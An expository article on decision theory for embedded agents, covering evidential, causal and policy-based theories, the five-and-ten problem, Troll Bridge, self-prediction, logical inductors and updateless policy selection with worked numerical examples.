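Everitt and colleagues give numbers for the example of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected. Infection has a utility of −10, and petting a kitten has a utility of 1. Infected agents pet with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, so an agent that pets is infected with probability 0.8, and one that refrains is infected with probability 0.2. The expected utility of petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of refraining is −2, so an evidential agent refrains. If infected and healthy agents were equally likely to pet, petting would have an expected utility of −4 and refraining −5. These values would be the same whether both groups petted half the time or one time in a thousand.

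In the second case, policies and environments are independent, so P(s|π) = P(s). The agent therefore learns nothing about its environment by conditioning on a policy, and the score reduces to the prior expected utility that policy selection maximises. The policy can still affect what happens in each environment. If the environment contains a predictor that responds to policies, an agent that one-boxes can expect to find the box full even though it learns nothing about the predictor from its own one-boxing.

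Newcomb's problem can also be written with a dependent policy distribution, as Everitt and colleagues do. In their version, the hidden fact is whether the box is full, and the predictor's accuracy appears only as a correlation between that fact and the agent's action. Conditioning still favours one-boxing, but this correlation has the same mathematical form as the one between petting and infection. A designer who wants the agent to take one box and pet the kitten could describe the predictor as responding to the policy, and make infection independent of the policy. The designer would then have to decide whether the policy is responsible for each correlation, which is what evidential, causal and functional decision theorists disagree about.

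An agent that knows itself well may not need this help. Soares and Fallenstein mention an argument by the philosopher Ellery Eells that self-knowledge usually stops evidential agents from choosing actions merely because they would be good news. If the parasite works by producing a fondness for cats, an agent that notices its fondness already has the evidence its decision would provide. Soares and Fallenstein reply with a version of XOR blackmail in which the letter depends on the agent's response itself, so the response remains informative whatever feelings the agent notices beforehand.

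### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

Everitt and colleagues extend evidential theory to agents that act repeatedly. Their agent has a model μ of the environment, including a hidden state s, and the model also assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions. They require the model to be "action-positive", which means that after any history that is possible in state s, every action has a positive probability in that state. Without this requirement, the agent could not always condition on an action it was considering. In their Newcomb example, the requirement rules out a perfect predictor by forcing the error rate above zero.

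The model is therefore wrong about the agent, whose actual policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning.

Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation and u(e) its utility. The *action-evidential value* of following a policy π is

V_A(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) [u(e) + V_A(hae)].

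The *policy-evidential value* is

V_P(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a, π later) [u(e) + V_P(hae)].

Here V(hae) is the value of continuing with π from the longer history, and "π later" means that all the agent's later actions agree with π. The two values differ only in what the agent treats as evidence about its next observation. The agent must have a finite lifetime, because the probability of agreeing with a given policy usually shrinks to zero over an infinite one. If the agent gives each of two actions a probability of 1/2 at every step, the probability of agreeing with a given policy for ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

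In the version of the kitten problem with a doctor, half of all agents are again infected, and the doctor's fee is 4. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten, while an infected agent that skips the doctor meets one only 20% of the time. The chances of petting are 0.8 and 0.2, as before. Either kind of evidential agent would refuse to pet a kitten, so it compares seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, with skipping the doctor and not petting.

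The action-evidential agent first considers what would follow from skipping the doctor. It has a 0.4 chance of meeting no kitten, in which case it is certainly infected and loses 10. It has a 0.6 chance of meeting one, after which not petting would lower its probability of infection to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3,

and it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account from the start that it would not pet a kitten. This lowers its chance of meeting no kitten to 10/31, and skipping the doctor becomes worth

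10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5,

so it stays away.

This result depends on an arbitrary detail of the example. The agent acts a second time even if there is no kitten, although the action then has no effect. The calculation assumes that this idle action agrees with the policy half the time. If it always agreed, the agent would get a different answer:

| What the agent conditions on | Chance of meeting no kitten | Value of skipping the doctor |
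|---|---|---|
| Skipping the doctor only | 0.40 | −4.3 |
| Its actions agreeing with the policy, if the idle action agrees half the time | 0.32 | −3.5 |
| Its actions agreeing with the policy, if the idle action always agrees | 0.49 | −5.1 |
| Being an agent that would not pet a kitten if it met one | 0.16 | −2.0 |

In the third row, an agent that meets no kitten is certain to agree with the policy. Agreement is then evidence that it met no kitten, and hence that it is infected, so the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. The last row uses a probability for what the agent would do if it met a kitten, whether or not it meets one. Policy selection that conditions on policies needs such probabilities, because the payoff can depend on responses the agent never gets to make, as in counterfactual mugging.

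If half of all agents are infected whatever their policy, seeing the doctor is worth the fee, because an agent who skipped the appointment and didn't pet would lose an average of 5.

Everitt and colleagues require policies to be time consistent, which means that each action is still best when the agent reaches it. This prevents an evidential agent from seeming to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rains, because that action would usually not be best once it is raining. But the requirement also excludes some good policies. When the agent can look into the box in Newcomb's problem, the policy of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, which ties for the highest. After looking, however, the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so the policy is not time consistent.

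### Intervening on actions or on the policy

Everitt and colleagues' proof that causal theory does not split in this way depends on how interventions work. An intervention sets an action and removes the probability that the model gave it. For an agent that acts twice, intervening on both actions gives

μ(e₁ | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_s μ(s) μ(e₁ | s, a₁) Σ_e₂ μ(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂),

where a₂ is the action that the policy prescribes after a₁ and e₁. The inner sum adds up the probabilities of everything the agent might observe at the end, so it equals 1. The rest is what the agent would get by intervening on a₁ alone. The evidential calculation also contains the factor μ(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁), the probability that the agent takes the second action in state s. That factor differs between infected and healthy agents, so it doesn't disappear from the sum.

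In the kitten example, the causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one. Skipping the doctor is then worth −4.4, so the agent sees the doctor.

A causal agent's beliefs about its policy can still affect its choices by changing what it thinks others have predicted. Suppose the contract that fines an agent for two-boxing, and causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, costs $600,000. Signing and taking one box is then worth $400,000. If the agent thinks that without the contract the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it values taking both boxes at $501,000 and doesn't sign. But if it is nearly certain that it would take both boxes, it should expect a predictor with 99% accuracy to leave the box empty. Not signing is then worth about $11,000, so it signs.

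The causal calculation also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that causal theory agrees with action-evidential theory if there is only one hidden state and all other uncertainty counts as chance. A causal agent with this model would refuse to pet the kitten. They leave open how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

Barnett keeps causal interventions but applies them to something else. In his *policy-based causal decision theory*, the causal graph contains a separate POLICY node, with an arrow to the agent's act. The expected utility of an action a is

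EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) U(o),

where o is an outcome and π_a means being the kind of agent that takes a in the present problem. In Newcomb's problem, another arrow runs from POLICY to the prediction. Intervening on the act leaves the prediction unchanged, but intervening on POLICY changes both, so Barnett's agent takes one box. This is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' proof, which concerns interventions on later actions and not on an earlier cause that those actions share with the prediction.

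Barnett considers conditioning on the policy instead but rejects it because of the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of the lesion but does not cause it. Intervening on POLICY leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, so his agent smokes, and it would pet the kitten for the same reason.

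The agent can make this calculation without a policy distribution if the graph specifies what follows from each policy. But someone has to decide what the POLICY node stands for and when it occurs. In a deterministic universe, the initial state determines the agent's policy, yet Barnett does not want to say that the agent controls that state. He proposes that the node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for an AI system would be its original source code.

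This choice lets Barnett answer Soares and Fallenstein's claim that a causal agent choosing a policy would treat its old code as fixed and so would pay the researcher with the virus. He replies that if the old code already determines the decision, then choosing a policy means choosing what that code does. The agent should therefore refuse to pay, and the researcher will foresee this. A causal theorist who thinks the agent controls only what happens from now on could reject where Barnett places the node, and Barnett's formula alone cannot prove this theorist wrong.

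The agent also needs to know how detailed its policies are. In the gym example, Barnett's agent considers only "join" and "do not join", and gives the same probability p to having registered whichever it chooses. If "register and then join" were a single policy, the agent would choose it and then join even if it had probably forgotten to register. Barnett argues that an agent cannot both control its registration through its policy and be unsure whether it registered. Barnett is stipulating that the policy and the past act are independent, and a designer makes the same kind of choice when setting up a policy distribution.

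### Policies the agent almost never follows

An agent that conditions on its policies can badly misjudge the unlikely ones. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent knows it will not take an action, that action has probability zero and its conditional value is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes the value defined but not necessarily sensible. In their example, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays disrupt it. When it conditions on taking that action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so it may conclude that a worse action is best.

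The *five-and-ten problem* shows how large the mistake can be. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and nothing else depends on its choice. Suppose it normally takes $5, but once in a thousand runs an internal fault makes it take $10 and causes $100 of damage. If it takes $10, the fault has certainly occurred, so the agent values taking $10 at 10 − 100 = −$90. It values taking $5 at $5, so it keeps taking $5.

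Making the fault rarer doesn't help as long as the agent never takes $10 for any other reason. Its estimate is accurate, since it ends up $90 worse off whenever it takes $10, but the estimate doesn't show what would happen if it took $10 deliberately. For $10 to look better than $5, the probability of a fault given that the agent takes $10 must be below 5%, which means the agent would have to take $10 without a fault more than nineteen times as often as with one.

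Conditioning can also make an unlikely action look too good. In a case from *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020), someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them intentionally. You decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, you probably didn't mean to close them, so closing your eyes has a high conditional value. Schwarz thinks causal theory can make the same mistake, because supposing that your eyes close doesn't settle whether you meant to close them.

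He solves this by changing what the agent conditions on. He makes each possible decision a basic element of the agent's probability model, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow from it. A robot might give a 90% chance to moving left after a certain motor command, and a lower chance if the floor is slippery. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would then condition on deciding to take $10, which excludes cases where a fault bypasses its decisions. But an agent that has never made this decision still needs another way to work out what would follow from it.

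The same problem can arise for an agent that reasons by formal proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that knows its own source code and chooses between $5 and $10. The agent looks for proofs of each action's result and takes the action with the best proven result. Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If the agent proves Q, it takes $5. It then doesn't take $10, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So Q is true if the agent proves it.

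The agent can follow this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove that a proof of Q would make Q true, it can prove Q. The agent can therefore prove that taking $10 would get it nothing, and if it finds this proof first, it takes $5. *Embedded Agency* notes that a little uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

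### Making the agent explore

A common remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it does not think best. Every action then has a positive probability, and the agent can learn what usually follows each one.

The agent switches to taking $10 only if it explores enough. Suppose again that the fault occurs once in a thousand runs. If the agent also takes $10 through exploration in 1% of runs, faults still account for about 9% of the times it takes $10, so it values taking $10 at about $0.90 and keeps preferring $5. If exploration leads it to take $10 in 2% of runs, that share falls below 5%, the value rises to about $5.20, and the agent switches. Once it takes $10 regularly, faults make up a tiny share of the cases, and the value approaches $9.90.

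According to *Embedded Agency*, this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. An agent that knows it will not explore this time can again be certain that it will take $5, and then has to condition on something it has ruled out. One way to avoid this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, so that it can't settle into confident predictions about itself.

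The rule has a stricter version for agents that use proofs. If such an agent proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. This "chicken rule" blocks the false proof about the $10, as long as the agent's logic is consistent, because the agent can't use a proof that it will take $5 as a reason to take $5. *Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post by a decision theorist, places the chicken rule at one end of a range and ordinary random exploration at the other. The rules in between have the agent take an action when it gives that action probability zero, or a probability below some small threshold.

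An agent can also explore whole policies. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that chooses a policy using an early state of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. Because it explores, this agent eventually learns the results of different policies and takes the $10.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads an agent to the wrong choice. The agent can get across a river by wading, for a payoff of 0, or by using a bridge. The payoff for crossing the bridge is 10 if it holds and −10 if a troll blows it up. The troll does so only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

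In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to anything its logic proves. It takes the action with the higher expected utility and wades if there is a tie. It also has a chicken rule, under which it crosses if it has given crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. The argument that the agent will not cross goes as follows:

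1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent then values crossing at −10 and wading at 0, so it won't cross to maximise expected utility.
3. If it does cross, it must therefore be following the chicken rule.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
5. The agent knows its own code and the troll's rule, so its logic can prove everything in steps 1 to 4. It can prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.
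6. By Löb's theorem, its logic proves that crossing leads to −10.
7. The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it wades.

The agent has some reason to be cautious. A sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent cannot be sure that its reasoning is sound or that it would cross for a good reason. But it could treat this as a risk and weigh it against the benefit of crossing. With a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The argument instead makes the agent certain of an explosion if it crosses, however unlikely it thought a fault in its reasoning was. It would therefore wade even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

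This is a logical version of the smoking lesion, with an inconsistency in the agent's logic in place of the lesion. The inconsistency would both make the agent cross and cause the harm, so the agent treats crossing as evidence of the inconsistency. *Troll Bridge* concludes that agents that reason from proofs about their actions resemble evidential agents, because both add an action to what they know and work out what follows.

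One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because a proof-based agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, and a system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent. The post's author replied with an analogy to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out what would follow from it without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. The author admitted that this principle wouldn't get the agent across the bridge. It suggests only that the agent is wrong to conclude that crossing would lead to an explosion.

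Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. The author answered that the troll's rule can be changed to fit those details. For instance, if the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can also blow up the bridge after ties, and a similar proof works.

Exploration does not solve the problem, because crossing at random is also crossing for a bad reason. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores, an agent that reasons about its own exploration can construct much the same proof. *Troll Bridge* claims, without giving the argument, that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, until it finds the proof and stops. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that choosing whole policies doesn't help either, but it gives only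 a proof sketch, which it describes as not checked in detail.

A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses regularly and the bridge holds. If it starts out doubtful, it crosses only when exploring, meets the troll each time, and may never learn that crossing can be good. So whether it fails depends on its initial beliefs, while the agent in the proof stops crossing regardless of them.

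*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) traces the problem to the assumption that an agent should condition on crossing to work out what would happen if it crossed, and proposes separating hypothetical from conditional reasoning. Intervening on the policy is one way to do this, since it would stop the agent from treating its decision to cross as a sign of a fault. But Barnett's graphs contain only physical causes and effects, and it is unclear how an inconsistency in a logical system would fit into them. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common.

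### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object much earlier, when the agent first assigns probabilities to its options, because they hold that an agent cannot do this while deciding between them. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Other people may still forecast the agent's choice, and the agent may forecast choices it is not yet deliberating about. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names Joyce and Alan Hájek as defenders of the opposite view.

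Spohn thought it absurd for people to have probabilities for things they can bring about as they please. This concern becomes more precise if we measure an agent's degree of belief by the odds at which it would bet, the usual approach, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If someone offers you a bet that you will order red wine, you can win by ordering red wine. The odds you accept then show how much you want the stakes and the wine, and don't measure a separate opinion about what you will do.

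Levi also worried that such probabilities would leave a theory of rational choice with nothing to recommend. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally, and knows which option is rational, must give every other option a probability of zero. It then seems to have only one option left. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is in a similar position once it is certain that it will take $5.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, begins with the point that a deliberating agent is uncertain what it will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He adds that people can compare the probabilities of their own options. Someone choosing a drink can judge that they are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink petrol. If you are choosing between two jobs and one employer raises the salary by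 $10,000, you would naturally become more confident that you will take that job, even before you have decided.

He also objects that the ban would make probabilities appear and disappear without any new evidence. Suppose that this afternoon you think you are 50% likely to order red wine tonight. That probability would have to disappear when you start deliberating at dinner and return when you decide. And if you have good evidence about what someone will choose, then discover that you are that person, it would be strange for your opinion to disappear.

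Hájek's most relevant objection for policy selection is that a ban on assigning probabilities to your own choices also rules out probabilities for other things. If you are certain that your twin will make the same choice as you, any probability you give to the twin's choice is also a probability for your own. Similarly, suppose a predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing and two-boxing 99% of the time, and you think the box is full with probability c. Your probability of one-boxing must then be (c − 0.01)/0.98. Someone who accepts the ban therefore cannot assign a probability to the box being full while choosing. The ban would also rule out a joint prior over the agent's own policy and the policies of other agents that resemble it.

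Hájek's opponents can accept these consequences, as he acknowledges. In her reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova agrees that some of the arguments he attacks are bad but thinks he misses the most plausible version of the view. She takes the view to be about which evidence a deliberating agent may take into account. An agent might then have probabilities for its options but not be entitled to use them as reasons. This fits the five-and-ten problem well, because the agent's belief that it will probably take $5 is harmless until it affects how the agent evaluates taking $10.

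*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of the dispute is about words. If degrees of belief are betting odds of Ramsey's kind, a deliberating agent has none for its own options, but the definition is easy to extend to cover them. On this account, Joyce disagrees with Ramsey's followers mainly because he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently. Schwarz describes models, developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent that decides on an option also becomes certain that it will take it. One person might call that certainty a belief about the future and another might call it an intention.

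*Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers the related claim that a free agent's choice might sometimes be impossible for anyone to predict, even someone who knows everything about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not randomise. For example, if an agent with a chicken rule learns of a firm prediction that it will not take an action, it takes that action, so such a prediction can't be correct if the agent knows of it. The rule doesn't prevent correct predictions that the agent never learns of.

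Agents may be able to score policies without settling the dispute. Hájek argues that conditional probabilities do not have to be ratios of unconditional ones. The probability that you order red wine, given that you order red wine, is 1 even if you have no unconditional probability of ordering it. Similarly, an agent could have a value for E[U | policy = π] without assigning any probability to following π. This would avoid dividing by zero and let Levi and Spohn keep their ban while evaluating options conditionally. But the conditional values would no longer follow from a probability distribution over policies, so the agent in the five-and-ten problem would need some other reason to believe that taking $10 is worth $10.

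## The prior over environments and when to fix the policy

Every problem so far has had given probabilities: the coin is fair, the predictor is right 99% of the time, one house in a hundred has termites. In practice, an agent has to supply these numbers itself. Bad starting numbers usually matter less as evidence comes in if the agent updates, but they keep their full influence if it selects a policy. This is because later evidence changes what the agent does only where the policy tells it to respond to that evidence. The agent must also decide when its prior stops changing, which is hard for any agent that needs time to think.

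### Two muggers who look alike

Suppose again that an agent may meet either of two muggers it cannot tell apart. The first is the usual one. The second also asks for $100 after tails, but after heads it gives the $10,000 to agents who would have refused. Let w be the first mugger's share of their joint prior weight. A policy of paying is worth $5,000w − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 − w), so paying is better only if w is above 50.5%. The same threshold applies to the accuracy of a single fallible predictor, because a predictor that gets the agent wrong gives out the $10,000 just as the second mugger does.

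Only the ratio of the two weights matters. The agent may think it has one chance in a billion of meeting either mugger, but if every other environment in its prior gives paying and refusing the same score, whether it should pay still depends on the 50.5% figure. The agent could easily have no evidence about this ratio. An agent that updates doesn't need to know the ratio, since it refuses both muggers once it has seen tails.

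If the muggers wore different badges, and each forecast how the agent would respond to that mugger's badge, the best policy would pay the first and refuse the second whatever the value of w. So a policy can use evidence, but whether it should depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows this with a biased coin. If the coin lands on one side, the agent loses $10 by paying. If it lands on the other, the agent may receive $100. All biases are equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses first.

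In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. The best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. If nine demonstration tosses all land on the losing side, the estimate is exactly 10/11. A tenth raises it to 11/12, so the agent refuses to pay.

In the other version, the chance of the $100 equals the probability that the agent would pay, summed over every demonstration it might have seen. If a run of tosses has prior probability r, agreeing to pay after that run adds r × 1/2 × $100 to the expected prize and costs at most r × $10. The best policy is therefore to pay regardless of what the demonstration showed. An agent following this policy still pays after watching a thousand losing tosses in a row, although it can see that it almost certainly had no chance of winning.

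Demski has also imagined a mugger who comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Under the prior, paying in the five-hundredth week is as good a bargain as paying in the first, so an agent that can afford it keeps paying, even after years of knowing that the outcome it is paying for did not happen.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, objects that defending a policy by its score under the prior assumes what it is meant to prove, since someone who sees that the transparent box is full no longer has the uncertainty in the prior. DiGiovanni accepts that it might be reasonable to convince yourself in advance that updatelessness is rational. The two muggers raise a further problem for people who reject this criticism, since they still need some way to decide which prior to use.

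### A coin made of arithmetic

The obvious candidate is the prior the agent had before it observed anything. But an agent can learn without observing anything, by working something out. Suppose the usual mugger replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, with odd counting as tails and even as heads. (To rule out a mugger who chose a digit already known to be odd, the agent can name the position itself before it hears the rules.)

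An agent that has not computed the digit gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so paying is worth $4,950 in advance, as it was with the coin. If the agent first computes the digit and finds that it is odd, paying is worth −$100. Computing the digit has the same effect as looking at the coin. An agent that thinks for a while before asking which policy is best has already updated on whatever it worked out.

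Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so a standard prior leaves no uncertainty about the trillionth digit for an updateless agent to use when choosing a policy. Policy selection with a logical coin therefore needs a prior that expresses logical uncertainty, which Demski and colleagues prefer to call "computational uncertainty". It also needs a way to reason about the digit having a different parity, even though an odd digit is odd in every possible world, whereas a coin that fell tails could have fallen heads. The mugger can still make a forecast, for instance by running a copy of the agent and telling it that the digit is odd. The agent's task is harder because it must value a branch that its own further reasoning may show to be contradictory.

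### Logical inductors

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way to assign such probabilities, called logical induction. Demski and colleagues explain it through the usual argument for the laws of probability. If someone's beliefs break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will accept and that is certain to lose them money overall. This is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than they do. In arithmetic, a bookmaker can take money from anyone just by computing for longer. Logical induction therefore only requires that the beliefs not be easy to exploit, where "easy" takes account of how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computation it needs.

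The algorithm works like a market. At each stage n, it assigns prices Pₙ to a finite list of statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares while a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader within a given limit on computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no quick method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the trillionth digit is odd" should settle near 1/2 and stay there until the algorithm has had time to compute the digit.

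This guarantee concerns the long run. The first prices can be almost anything, because the inductor has not yet had time to correct them.

### Choosing early and acting late

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) splits the agent's thinking into a short early part and a long later part. Let n be the stage by which the agent has to act, and let f be a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. The agent then proceeds as follows:

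1. It runs a logical inductor to stage m = f(n), which is much earlier than n.
2. It takes a set of candidate policies. Each is a program that receives the complete list of prices Pₙ and returns an action.
3. It scores each policy p by E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p), the utility that the early prices lead it to expect if it selects p.
4. It selects the policy with the highest score, except in occasional exploration rounds, when it selects one at random.
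5. It runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the resulting prices to the selected policy, which returns the action.

In the doctor's problem, the observation was a test result. Here it is everything the agent will have worked out by stage n. The agent decides how to respond to its own conclusions before it reaches them.

The third step uses x because n may be too large for the early market to have prices for statements about it. The agent instead refers to n indirectly, as some number x for which f(x) = m. The exploration rounds follow a rule that the early market cannot predict. The set of candidates has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but if it grew too fast, the policy with the top score would often be overrated. If it grows slowly enough, a trader can find overrated policies near the top and profit by betting against them, which corrects the scores.

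Many useful policies are short programs that rely on the later prices for most of their reasoning. One is "take the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ". This policy is action selection, so the agent can still choose to update on everything if that looks best at stage f(n).

For the logical coin, paying looks best if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), because the early price of "the digit is odd" is then about 1/2 and the policy "pay if the digit turns out to be odd" scores $4,950. By stage n the agent may know that the digit is odd, but it still pays because the policy is already in place. If the digit is easy enough to compute by stage f(n), early prices already reflect the answer and the agent refuses to pay.

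### Agent Simulates Predictor

Newcomb's problem usually features a predictor that is much better at forecasting than the agent. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. An agent that updates on this information then takes both boxes. The predictor can still work out in general terms that such an agent will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's ability to compute the prediction therefore leaves it with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

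In Demski's version, the predictor runs a logical inductor to stage g(n), which is earlier than n, and fills the box if the inductor gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. Suppose the agent selects its policy at a stage f(n) that is much earlier than g(n). The predictor then works out which policy the agent selected, and the agent learns the forecast afterwards. When the agent selects its policy, it doesn't know what the predictor will do but expects the forecast to match the policy, so it selects one that takes one box even after computing that the box is full.

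The best policy here is to randomize, one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. This keeps the box full and collects the extra $1,000 on almost 5% of occasions, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead filled the box with an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent would one-box, each percentage point of two-boxing would cost about $10,000 and bring in $10, so the best policy would be to one-box every time.

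### UDT 2

Wei Dai had described a similar difficulty in a January 2011 note, which he later published in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Two updateless agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. While B tries to derive the consequences of cooperating and defecting, it is likely to simulate A and so learn A's move, without having chosen to update on it. B then treats A's move as fixed, and defecting is better for B whatever that move is. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate either. Dai called this the problem of "unintentional simulation".

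Under UDT 2, his remedy, the agent goes back to an earlier state of belief, briefly searches for the policy that does best by those beliefs, and then applies it to all its current beliefs. Such a policy can require B to cooperate with A even after B's longer calculation has revealed A's move.

This is so close to the 2017 proposal that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked whether there was any difference. Demski replied that he knew of no problem that his version should get right and UDT 2 should get wrong. Unlike UDT 2, his version has a precise definition. It is also only mostly updateless, and f sets how much the agent works out before it commits to a policy. Dai himself has said that he is not very happy with UDT 2.

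### No right moment to choose

The 2017 proposal depends on f, and Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because he has no principle for choosing it. If f grows slowly, the agent stays ignorant of easier digits and can accept more muggings, but it selects policies using cruder beliefs. Suppose the market needs 50 stages before its prices are sensible. If f is the logarithm to base 2, the agent must reach stage 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, before it uses those prices to select policies. With a faster-growing f, the agent gets there sooner, but by then the market may have computed the digit or the predictor's forecast.

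How early the agent must fix its policy also depends on the problem. In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers, gives it an arbitrary utility function, and switches it on only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it selects its policy before it knows that it exists, it chooses to plant. But agents are naturally given axioms about themselves or sense data, and an agent can infer its own existence from either straight away, so no value of f is early enough.

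Readers suggested ways to avoid the choice. One was to look for muggings at the very beginning and decide immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the market's first prices are too poor for it even to recognise a mugging. Another was to add a layer, so that the market at stage f(f(n)) decides how to use the market at stage f(n), which in turn decides how to use the market at stage n. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much too soon but leave the first decision to an even less informed market. The question of how fast f should grow remains, and Soto thinks nobody can answer it in general, because choosing exactly which information to ignore requires either having already thought about that information or being lucky with the prior.

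Demski would prefer to let people's intuitions guide what to be updateless about. An AI system that updates on too little could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, as the weekly mugger's victim gives up money for an outcome that never happened. If it updates on too much, it could lose the benefits of cooperating with others who reason as it does. Changing f does not help with some problems. On Troll Bridge, for example, the agent stops crossing under any f that keeps growing, because the early market eventually finds the proof.

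The proposal suggests a different way to think about logical counterfactuals, the suppositions about a function's other outputs that FDT needs. Someone outside a decision problem can consider what would happen if the agent chose differently by imagining another agent in its place. To the agent, its own choice is just one more fact it has not yet worked out. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* recovers something like the outside view by going back to a stage at which the agent could still have turned out to have any of its policies, and conditioning on each one. Each stage gives a slightly different account of what depends on the choice. Demski thinks that none of these accounts is the correct one, although some have most of the properties people want.

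### Does updatelessness only move the problem into the prior?

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) generalises this difficulty to everything an agent might learn. Knowing the trillionth digit of π could help the agent in many situations, but if its choices depend on the digit, it loses the benefit of having a single policy for both possibilities. The agent cannot avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already updated. Otherwise, the agent needed a policy before it learned anything.

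Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Information cannot hurt it unless someone deliberately punishes agents for having it. Soto agreed with this description and said that his argument never required an agent to fear learning. The agent must still use its prior to decide which later actions should depend on which later information, and no rule settles this for all priors. It has to decide before it has seen how its choice works out.

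This is harmless when the agent knows which situations it will face. Suppose it knows there will be exactly two: a quiz host may ask for the trillionth digit, and a mugger may use that digit as a coin flip. The agent can adopt a policy of using the digit for the quiz and disregarding it for the mugging, and lose nothing. Soto worries that real agents can't list their future situations like this. They don't know which facts will be useful or harmful, or even which facts there are to learn.

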